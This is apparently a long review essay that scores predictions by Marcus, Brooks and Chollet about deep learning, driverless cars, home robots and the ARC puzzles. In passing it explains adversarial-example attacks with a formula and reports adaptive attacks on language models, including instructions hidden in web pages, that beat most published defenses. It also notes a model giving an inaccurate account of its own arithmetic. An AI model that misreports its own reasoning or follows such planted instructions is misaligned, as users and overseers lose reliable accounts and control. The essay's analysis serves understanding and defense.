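*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found a similar benefit on an easier set of market questions, where a system's score improved from 0.116 without search to 0.085 when it could plan its own searches. Those events had already happened, so search results could reveal the answers, and the team estimated that about 1.65% did. Tao and colleagues used saved pages, which avoid this problem. When they repeated their searches after the events, they found much worse leaks. Even with date filters on, one service's results nearly stated the outcome for 92% of the questions.

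Models can still make poor forecasts when they use search. Before a September decision by Norway's central bank, all four models lowered their estimates because their notes focused on softer inflation. The market moved the other way, and the bank raised rates. The models also didn't get more accurate as events drew closer.

Marcus's challenge that deep learning presumes a stable world still holds for models working from their training data alone, which forecast badly. It is weaker against systems with current information. Teams of bots with that information roughly match professional forecasters on events a few weeks or months away, including in politics and economics, though markets still do better.

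### Opacity

Marcus complained that developers could identify a network's parts only by position, such as the fifth unit in the third layer, whereas a programmer can name a variable "last_character_typed". This limitation matters to someone who wants to know why a system made a particular trade or diagnosis. Marcus conceded that it might not matter in the long run if systems were robust enough.

The notes in the central bank example show which evidence the models mentioned, and researchers used them to see where the forecasts went wrong. Although the notes look like an explanation, they don't show what happened inside the network.

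Interpretability research tries to find that out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached individual answers. They trained a second set of units to imitate parts of the model, so that many of the new units each responded to one recognizable idea. They could then map which ideas influenced which on the way to an answer, and check the map by switching ideas on or off in the original model.

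When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated units for Texas and then units for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas units with ones for California, it answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step. But the model misdescribed how it did arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

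So a model's own account can be wrong, and researchers can sometimes catch the error. But the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations were partial. A bank or hospital could not rely on it to fully explain any given decision. The verdict on opacity is "narrowed", because Marcus was describing networks whose units hardly anyone could label. This verdict is less secure than those on causation and forecasting, since the evidence is from early 2025 and concerns a small model.

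### Answers that can't be fully trusted

Marcus listed several adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network err. One network mistook lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs, and another mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.

The method is back-propagation turned around. Instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the error, an attacker keeps them fixed, works out how each pixel affects the error, and changes the pixels to increase it. If x is the image, L the error and ε a small number, the simplest version is:

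x′ = x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

Each pixel changes by at most ε, which may be too little to see. But a modest color image has around 150,000 values, and the effects add up when they all shift in the most harmful direction. The printed turtle had to fool the network from many angles, so its makers chose a shell pattern that would do so on average across many simulated views.

Marcus wrote that four years of research had produced no robust solution to adversarial examples. The main defense since then has been to train networks on such examples, which helps but falls well short of solving the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a record accuracy of about 74% under a standard attack on small pictures in ten categories. Ordinary networks classify nearly all of these pictures correctly when nobody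 has tampered with them.

Attackers of language models change words, for example to get a forbidden answer or to hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against each of 12 published defenses. The attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. A defense that stops known attacks may therefore fail against attacks designed specifically for it.

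Models can also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. In the *ForecastGym* test, events to which Claude Sonnet 5 gave around a 5% chance happened 38% of the time. In one case, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for pages about an upcoming match. A made-up quarterback misled the reading systems of 2017 in a similar way, but here the distraction was an ordinary web page. Models also invent facts.

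The challenge still stands for both image classifiers and language models. A robust defense may have appeared since the latest of these attack studies, in October 2025, but it would have to withstand attackers who know how it works.

### Engineering

Marcus's last challenge was that deep learning is difficult to engineer with. He quoted a Google team that called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt", meaning that it is quick to build a system that works in some circumstances but hard to guarantee that it will work in others. He also cited the researcher Léon Bottou's point that engineers build airplane engines from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee, while machine learning offers no comparable parts.

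Businesses have adopted AI systems without the guarantees. In July 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, were using its Gemini Enterprise product, according to AdNews' *Google's search advertising shows 'AI is additive'* (2026). That figure counts companies that use the product for any purpose, so it is weak evidence of how much they entrust to it.

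Bottou's point about parts has held up. Chen and colleagues tested the same models on their causal questions in several set-ups. One let the model write code as it went, and another split the work into separate stages for planning, analysis, interpretation and designing experiments. The separate stages raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 86% to 94% but cut GPT-6 Astra's from 77% to 41%, even though Astra was the best model at repairing broken systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90% on the questions but repaired almost nothing. An engineer could not have predicted these results from the models' scores elsewhere and would have had to test each combination.

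Mathematical guarantees exist for some narrow properties. In randomized smoothing, a model labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and the most common label is chosen. This can establish, with very high confidence, that no change to the image below a certain size would alter the result, but not that the label is right. Nobody has an equivalent for the open-ended work that companies now give to language models.

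This challenge has narrowed. Deep learning is practical enough for very wide use, but developers still learn whether a system works in new circumstances mainly by trying it.

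## 2018: Brooks's dated predictions for robots and driverless cars

Unlike Marcus, who set no deadlines for his ten challenges, Brooks dated nearly all the predictions he published on 1 January 2018. His list runs to 2050, when he will be 95, and he promised to score it every January until then.

Brooks based his dates on how far each technology had already come. He assumed a technology was very far off if nobody had shown it working in a lab, and still far off if only prototypes existed. It might arrive fairly soon if versions were already in wide use and needed only gradual improvement. He also expected adoption to be slow even when nothing technical stood in the way. For example, engineers defined IPv6, which gives the internet more addresses, in 1996, but at the end of 2017 it carried only 2% to 20% of traffic, depending on the type.

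Most of the entries are "no earlier than" (NET) predictions, and Brooks said he was "100% sure" of those dates. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one commenter complained that a NET 2025 prediction about flying cars would count as correct even if they arrived in 2060. Another replied that Brooks was answering the promises executives were making at the time. Brooks has collected 20 of those promises about self-driving cars, and by his count none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true. Given those promises, "not before 2025" was a real prediction, though easier to get right than an exact year.

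These are his main entries, slightly shortened:

| Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Failed if the Phoenix suburbs count |
| Such services in 10 major US cities | NET 2025 | Held |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Likely to hold |
| Driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major US city | NET 2032 | Failed for the technology, arguable for the business |
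| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | Held, though critics dispute his test |
| The same robot as an expensive product, then an affordable one | NET 2030, NET 2035 | Not due |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Not due |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Has not happened as worded |

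### Waymo's taxis

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the best test of the taxi predictions. In mid-November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, earlier than Brooks's first entry allowed, unless those suburbs don't count as a major city. He did better on the speed of expansion. He had said that ten cities would not be reached before 2025, and Waymo was in five at the end of that year. By November 2026 it had 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A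 Series Of Incidents*. Some areas contain more than one big city, such as San Francisco and San Jose in the San Francisco Bay Area, but reaching 50 cities before 2028 would still take a very large expansion in a single year.

Brooks's clearest miss is his prediction that no driverless taxi service would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. That month he also added a scoring category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the predicted event but depend on people behind the scenes.

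### The people behind the cars

On the usual scale of driving automation, a level 4 car never needs a human to take over, although it may be restricted to certain places and weather. Brooks says his predictions implicitly meant level 4 and that Waymo falls short of it. In July 2026 he described three groups of people who help the cars, none of whom steer them remotely. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff answer the cars' requests for help and can tell them, for example, to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers go out to fix small physical problems, such as a door a passenger left open, for around $20 a time.

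A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's cars can depend on remote staff. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended the service. It later said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

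Brooks had his own encounter with a Waymo a month earlier. A delivery truck was parked outside his house on a steep street, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. The empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time he walked at it until it backed away. Eventually it turned around and left, which he took to mean a remote worker had stepped in.

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars get remote help. Brooks says they are believed to get it every few miles, but he gives no source. A commenter in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News thread started by calvinfo, pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per "disengagement" in California in 2024. Another replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, so remote advice isn't counted. If the cars asked for help once per ride, half a million rides a week would produce an average of about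 50 requests a minute.

Brooks's critics think he is reading his own terms too strictly. One commenter accused him of "rules lawyering". In the 2025 discussion, another argued that a definition of self-driving is useless if it puts Waymo in the same class as cruise control. A third suggested that plenty of human drivers would also benefit from a remote adviser. Brooks also objects that paying remote staff reduces the savings from removing the driver. But one person may be able to look after many cars, just as one factory operator can run eight machines.

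The original wording supports the critics, because Brooks's 2018 post set no condition about remote help and described the cars that Waymo had just begun running in Phoenix without anyone inside as "actual unoccupied cars". His better defense is that the post also said his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" and that the true test was whether the owners were making money. He puts Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year in late 2025 but gives no figure for profit. He can also point to the word "arbitrary", since Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. He can still argue about the business and the exact stopping place, but he was wrong about how soon a car could do most of a taxi driver's job.

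### Crashes and freeways

According to Fortune, Waymo analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An independent analysis would be more convincing. Brooks made no prediction about crash rates, but the figure is relevant to the argument about remote staff. Those staff can respond to a car's requests for help but can't brake for it in an emergency, so most of that safety record must come from the car's own driving.

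Waymo's cars have done worse on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. One had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas of the country where it had offered them, but kept running on city streets. It had already pulled back from freeways in May.

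Brooks anticipated this kind of trouble. His 2018 post listed temporary road signs and encounters with police among the hard cases for driverless cars, though he was thinking of city streets.

Brooks was wrong about how cities would respond to driverless cars. He expected the cars to spread through special lanes and districts closed to human drivers, where they could coordinate with one another. He predicted a driverless-only freeway lane no earlier than 2021, and a major city banning human-driven cars from a sizable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. No city has done either. In July 2026 he said he had been "overly optimistic" about the bans, and that nowhere except perhaps Singapore had even considered one. Waymo's cars learned to drive among human drivers instead. His "no earlier than" dates count as correct, but the events may never happen.

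### Robots in the home

Brooks expected that, before 2026, no lab would demonstrate a robot that could find its way around "just about any US home", including the steps, the mess and the tight gaps between furniture. In July 2026 he said there still hadn't been a demonstration. He had written that January that Amazon's Astro and a robot vacuum from Matic find their way around houses well, but that neither can handle a step.

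Small four-legged robots can climb steps, but Brooks excludes them because they are unsafe around children and can't do anything useful once they get somewhere. His critics pointed out that neither condition was in the 2018 entry. One defender answered that these robots charge through clutter instead of navigating around it. That is a fairer reason to exclude them, because it relies on the original wording. A four-legged robot that could navigate around clutter in a series of unfamiliar houses would meet the challenge even if it had no hands.

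Two other entries are for more capable robots, both NET 2028. One is a robot that can help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. The other is a deployed robot that can carry a package from a vehicle into a house, which Brooks says a nine-year-old could do at an unfamiliar address if the package was light enough. In July 2026 he declared both predictions correct 18 months early, because nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of the care tasks or plausibly demonstrated the delivery. He will probably be right, but strictly speaking neither prediction can be scored until the end of 2027. He also said he had been "way too optimistic" in 2018 about how soon governments would fund the basic research needed for elder care.

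Humanoid robots are the industry's main hope for this work. Brooks gave a bleak account of them in January 2026. Videos showed them handling objects on their own, usually with a slow pinch, but when companies demonstrated the same skills in person, an operator controlled the robot. The companies' plans for customers' homes also relied on remote operators. Cutting power to the motors, as the red button on an ordinary industrial robot does, may also cause a two-legged robot to fall on someone. Lighter robots are less dangerous when they fall, but they are too weak to support an elderly person.

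Brooks has a conflict of interest, because he has sold thousands of upper-body humanoids to factories and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots. But some of his rivals agreed with him. He quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of the home-robot company Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. Agility Robotics' chief technology officer said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. These admissions are better evidence than promotional videos, though independent tests in ordinary homes would be better still. On the evidence available, the household challenges remain unmet, and the prediction about hands, on which many of them depend, still holds.

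### Hands

Brooks's prediction of "dexterous robot hands generally available" is hard to score because he never said how dexterous the hands had to be. When a reader asked for a test in 2018, Brooks joked that he would know a dexterous robot when he shook hands with it.

Brooks reported in January 2026 that suction grippers had become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, while progress on hands with fingers had been very slow. Suction is easier to control because the robot mainly has to choose where to place the soft cup, which bends to fit the object and holds it by suction. A hand with fingers has to keep adjusting its grip as the object moves or slips. Brooks thinks companies are training such hands on the wrong data, relying on what can be seen and neglecting forces. If he's right, more of the same data won't solve the problem. He now predicts that the dexterity of robots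 in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036. Other forecasters have used robots that cook or wash dishes as tests, and one that worked in ordinary kitchens could prove him wrong sooner.

### The next big thing

Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it by 2018. He says this came true with language models. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced their basic design in June 2017, and ChatGPT made them famous at the end of 2022. He admits he had no idea in 2018 that language models would be the next big thing.

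A commenter in the 2025 discussion called the prediction "clearly false" because language models are deep learning on a larger scale. Brooks had met a similar objection within days of publishing the list, when a reader he addressed as Yann compared deep learning to the heat engine, a general idea that would outlive particular versions such as the steam engine. Brooks replied that he only meant the hype would move on to a new "poster child", a description that fits language models very well.

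However, they don't fit the wording in the table. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that language models are built on the same kind of networks, and he predicted that no clear replacement for those networks would emerge by 2036. He was right that the key idea was already in print and about when the excitement would shift. But nothing has replaced deep learning, and the prediction as worded has until the end of 2027 to come true.

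## 2019: Chollet's puzzles for testing reasoning on new problems

In November 2019 Chollet, then an engineer at Google, released a set of puzzles to measure reasoning on new problems, which he thought most AI tests missed. The puzzles had an exact scoring rule, so there was less room to argue about the results than with Brooks's forecasts.

### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and that ability will be useful elsewhere. The same doesn't follow for a chess program, because its developers can give it the skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice.

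He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills it doesn't yet have. For systems that reach the same skill on the same range of tasks, his formula comes down roughly to this:

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Prior knowledge is whatever the system already had that helps with the task, and experience is what it saw while learning the task. A system that masters a very unfamiliar task from three examples scores higher than one that needed a million examples or one whose developers programmed in the answer.

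Chollet admitted that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical, so he designed his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), to control for it. The test has 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule and about three worked examples. The rules rely only on ideas he considered nearly innate, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and movement toward a goal. He kept 200 puzzles private.

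Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, on five-by-five grids. In the first example, a red square is at the left end of the second row and a blue square is at the right end. In the output, the red square has moved three places right and touches the blue one. In the second example, a red square is in the fourth row of the middle column and a blue square is at the top of that column. In the output, the red square has moved up two places and again touches the blue one.

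"Move three places right" fits only the first example, while "slide toward blue until they touch" fits both. The test grid has a red bar, two squares tall, in the third and fourth rows of the last column, and a blue square at the left end of the third row. The bar should slide left to the second column. Only its top half shares a row with the blue square, but the whole bar moves because it is one object. The solver has to produce the whole output grid, and a single wrong square means failure.

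### What Chollet said machines would not do

In 2019 Chollet wrote that ARC "cannot be meaningfully approached by current machine learning techniques, including Deep Learning". This claim covers only the methods of the time. He expected the solution to come from program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that turns each example's input into its output. Researchers would first have to design a programming language with the near-innate ideas built in, a step he considered critical to progress toward general AI.

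He was more specific about language models in June 2024, when he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for solving ARC. In an interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he said he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% within a year. He didn't rule it out, but warned that a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. To change his mind about language models, he would need to see many cases of a model adapting on the fly to something truly new.

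Chollet regarded language models as large memories that fill gaps between things they have seen, with no way to adapt during the test. He pointed to a small model from the researcher Jack Cole that adjusted its weights for each puzzle before answering and scored 35%. Without that step, such models scored 1% or 2%. When Patel replied that many believers in scaling also thought models needed to adapt during a test, but expected this to be a fairly simple addition, Chollet said it was "everything."

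### The first two sets of puzzles

Early results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% on his puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o had reached only 5% by early 2024, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes better results from program search in a 2020 contest, whose winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In the foundation's 2024 contest, systems that trained further during the test raised the record on the private set to 53.5%.

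Reasoning models then improved quickly. OpenAI's o1 scored up to 32%, and in December 2024 its successor o3 scored 87.5% on hidden puzzles, as Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported. Chollet had estimated that the average person would score about 85%. Published estimates of o3's cost ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of dollars per puzzle, while a person takes about 30 seconds to solve one.

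Six months before o3's result, Chollet had doubted that AI would reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1. He called o3 "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said it could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. ARC-AGI-1 counts as met, and *PotARCin* (2026) describes it as close to saturated.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning. The foundation tested it on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable. They took about five minutes per puzzle, ten times as long as on the first set. Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% and a smart person over 95%. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% on the private set, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

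A year later, four teams passed the contest's 85% threshold on the private set. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). AI systems have therefore met the ARC-AGI-2 threshold too. The evidence is especially good because contest entries run without internet access, so no AI company sees the private puzzles.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, in which several copies of an open language model each wrote and tested a program for the puzzle. A further step compared their solutions and revised the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Chollet had sketched a similar method in 2019, a search for programs that reproduce the examples, but he thought researchers would first need to design a special language for writing them. This entry used a general-purpose language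 model to write the programs and didn't need a special language.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a system gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more moves than the human baseline. To set that baseline, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. Because this leaves out people who got stuck, a typical person would probably score below 100%.

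The models' scores rose enormously within the year:

| Model | When reported | Standard set-up | With the company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

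The scores through September come from the "semi-private" games, which the foundation hides from the public but uses to test commercial models. Faisal doesn't say which set of games the December scores come from.

The two columns differ in what a model can remember. In the standard set-up, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this was lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The two settings preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. The foundation now reports results both ways. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra's runs cost about $26,000 for the standard score and $19,000 for the higher one. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they could try about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed.

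*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the higher score to the harness, the software around a model. But this harness contains no knowledge of the games. It preserves the model's own reasoning, and human players can remember their thoughts too. The standard set-up is useful for comparing models with one another, while the one with memory is fairer for comparing models with people.

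Other harnesses give much more help. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions and plan inside the program. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from about 13% to 95%, but only on the public games, which developers can study while they build a system.

Models with their own memory features have met the ARC-AGI-3 challenge. However, the foundation had defined success by performance on the fully private games, and GPT-6 Astra played the semi-private ones. In the contest, where systems run offline on limited hardware, the best score was 72.56%. Models that keep only their notes have narrowed the gap but not met the challenge.

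The foundation had also expected people to need fewer moves than machines, even once machines could finish the games. But with its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

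### Whether reasoning models refute the claim

On the simplest reading, reasoning models proved Chollet wrong. They are still neural networks that produce one token at a time, and their weights don't change while they work on a puzzle. Chollet had doubted that "an LLM" would reach 80%, and o3 was an LLM in the usual sense of the term.

Chollet thinks reasoning models succeeded because they are no longer plain language models. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls reasoning during the test the key innovation and notes that models without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Six months before o3, Chollet had already told Patel that language models lacked the ability to adapt during the test. His narrower claim, that language models cannot solve these puzzles when they answer without intermediate work, still holds.

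But Chollet had also said that the missing piece would not be straightforward to add. OpenAI added it within months, and unlike Cole's system, it didn't require changing the weights for each puzzle. Chollet was therefore right about what language models lacked but wrong about how soon they would get it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model's use of symbolic notes about the games "extraordinarily" vindicating, but said the key unknown was how robust that ability is.

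The models may also have had practice. The foundation believes that companies trained models on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 used ARC's color names for the digits in a grid, although the prompt never mentioned ARC or its color code. That shows the model had been trained on ARC material, but not that practice explains its score. Success on unfamiliar games is harder to explain by practice, though a company could train models on similar games too.

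Practice counts against a system under Chollet's definition because it increases the denominator of his fraction. GPT-6 Astra needs few moves to learn a new game, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much relevant knowledge it started with, so its scores can't establish how intelligent it is in his sense. Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that efficient learning from little data remains unsolved. His small network, trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set, which is impressive for 67 cents but only about half the average person's score.

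### Whether the target moved

The foundation says it is chasing "a moving target", the remaining gap between AI and people. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he would keep adding puzzles, and he listed the test's fixed format as a weakness, which is some evidence that the later versions aren't just a way to avoid admitting defeat. He suggested letting the test-taker ask for new examples and get feedback, and testing how quickly game-playing systems learn unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 follows that plan fairly closely. Each version gets its own verdict here because success on an earlier one still counts after a harder one is released.

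Chollet's view of what success on ARC would show did change. In 2019 he suggested that a machine with human-level results on ARC could learn from a few demonstrations to do a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence. He called this "highly speculative" and said it might prove completely wrong. He and the foundation now say that even solving ARC-AGI-3 isn't proof of AGI. This is a reasonable response to systems that solve the puzzles but fail at other things, but it also means that the original puzzles were a weaker test of general intelligence than he had hoped.

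ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, may be a bigger departure. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Most people can learn an unfamiliar game in a few minutes, but far fewer ever have an idea that nobody has had before. A low score on such a test would be weak evidence about Chollet's 2019 claim, which concerned puzzles that ordinary people can solve.

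## 2020 to 2023: Everyday questions that language models got wrong

Chollet tested machines on puzzles nobody had seen before, while other critics asked about everyday things, such as trophies on a table or clothes at the dry cleaner's. They thought a system that failed such questions must lack something basic, however well it wrote.

### A test of common sense that fell in 2019

The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed a test for this kind of knowledge in 2010. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two:

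- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The machine is given one of the two sentences, chosen at random, and has to say what "it" means. A rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right only half the time. The changed word is the only clue, and using it seemed to require knowing how objects fit into containers.

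In the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge contest, no system did much better than guessing. By November 2019, a language model had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accept that machines beat the test but conclude that it never measured common sense. Marcus is a co-author, and Davis had written most of the schemas. They had assumed that machines would need common sense for the task because people use it. But developers had trained the successful systems further on similar pronoun questions, so a model might use the fact that small things fit into large ones only to interpret pronouns.

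In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem without getting any closer to understanding language. Davis's later tests of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fit that view. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, he was confident that it would do well on Winograd schemas, but he easily found other everyday questions that it got wrong. He admits to some cherry-picking.

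### Trophies, cookies and grape juice

GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, wrote fluent paragraphs and could complete "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), Marcus credited it for this, then listed simple prompts that it completed absurdly. He concluded that it "has no idea what it is talking about". He also saw GPT-2 as a huge experiment on the philosopher John Locke's view that minds learn nearly everything from experience. He thought the experiment had failed so far and that it was time to invest in other approaches.

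GPT-3, which appeared within months, was over 100 times larger than GPT-2 but worked in much the same way. That summer someone gave it several of Marcus's prompts through a text-adventure game in which the model played Stephen Hawking. According to the transcript in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, GPT-3 answered correctly that drinking acid by the bottle would kill you, that an anvil would crush your foot, and that if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, A is bigger than C. But it also answered that three plates with one cookie on each held eight cookies in total.

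Marcus and Davis then wrote questions for GPT-3. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* explains that OpenAI refused them access, so the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay ran 157 tests for them. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they concluded that the model was "a fluent spouter of bullshit" and couldn't reliably interpret the world.

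In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the published failures on a newer version of GPT-3. These are some of the results from Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, with the prompts shortened:

| Prompt | Original completion | GPT-3 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another. The total is | five (GPT-2) | three |
| Four plates with one cookie on each. The total is | 24 (GPT-2) | 4 |
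| I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent | Creole (GPT-2) | Greek |
| A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | 6–8 drops of beer (GPT-2) | a third of a litre of water |
| You accidentally add a little grape juice to your cranberry juice and drink it. | You are now dead (GPT-3, 2020) | You take a sip to see whether it spoils the taste |
| A table is wider than the doorway. To get it through, you must | remove the door and saw it in half (GPT-3, 2020) | take off the table's legs |
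| A lawyer's suit is stained but his bathing suit is clean. He should | wear the bathing suit to court (GPT-3, 2020) | wear it and explain himself to the court |

Alexander counted five to seven of GPT-2's nine failures as fixed, and four and a half of GPT-3's six. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's exact examples.

Some of the original failures had more to do with the prompt than with the model's knowledge, because these models continued a text instead of answering a question. In one prompt, the writer grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and speaks a language fluently. People who write this probably don't mean English, and GPT-3 continued the text with "Spanish". When Alexander asked for the person's most likely first language, its answer was English.

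Marcus and Davis responded by testing the new version on about 80 of their questions, including ones the old version had got right. They reported in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus 2022) that the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%. They pointed out that Alexander had used only questions the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. This is a serious flaw, because a model that gets every question right half the time at random will get about half of its earlier failures right on a second try, even if it hasn't changed. Some answers did get worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three more arrive, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

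However, a score of 50% on this set was better than it sounds, because Davis and Marcus graded strictly. In one question, a diner had soup but no spoon, and the model suggested asking the waiter for one. They marked the answer a failure because it added that a fork or a straw might do if there were no spoons. Other questions were hard for people as well. One asked what an astronaut on the Moon would see if she looked at Earth during a solar eclipse (a full Earth with the Moon's shadow on it). In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that a five-year-old had scored 73% on Marcus's questions, against GPT-3's 63%. This was only one child, but Alexander's point was that a five-year-old's brain isn't missing a component for common sense, so errors like these don't prove that a language model is missing one.

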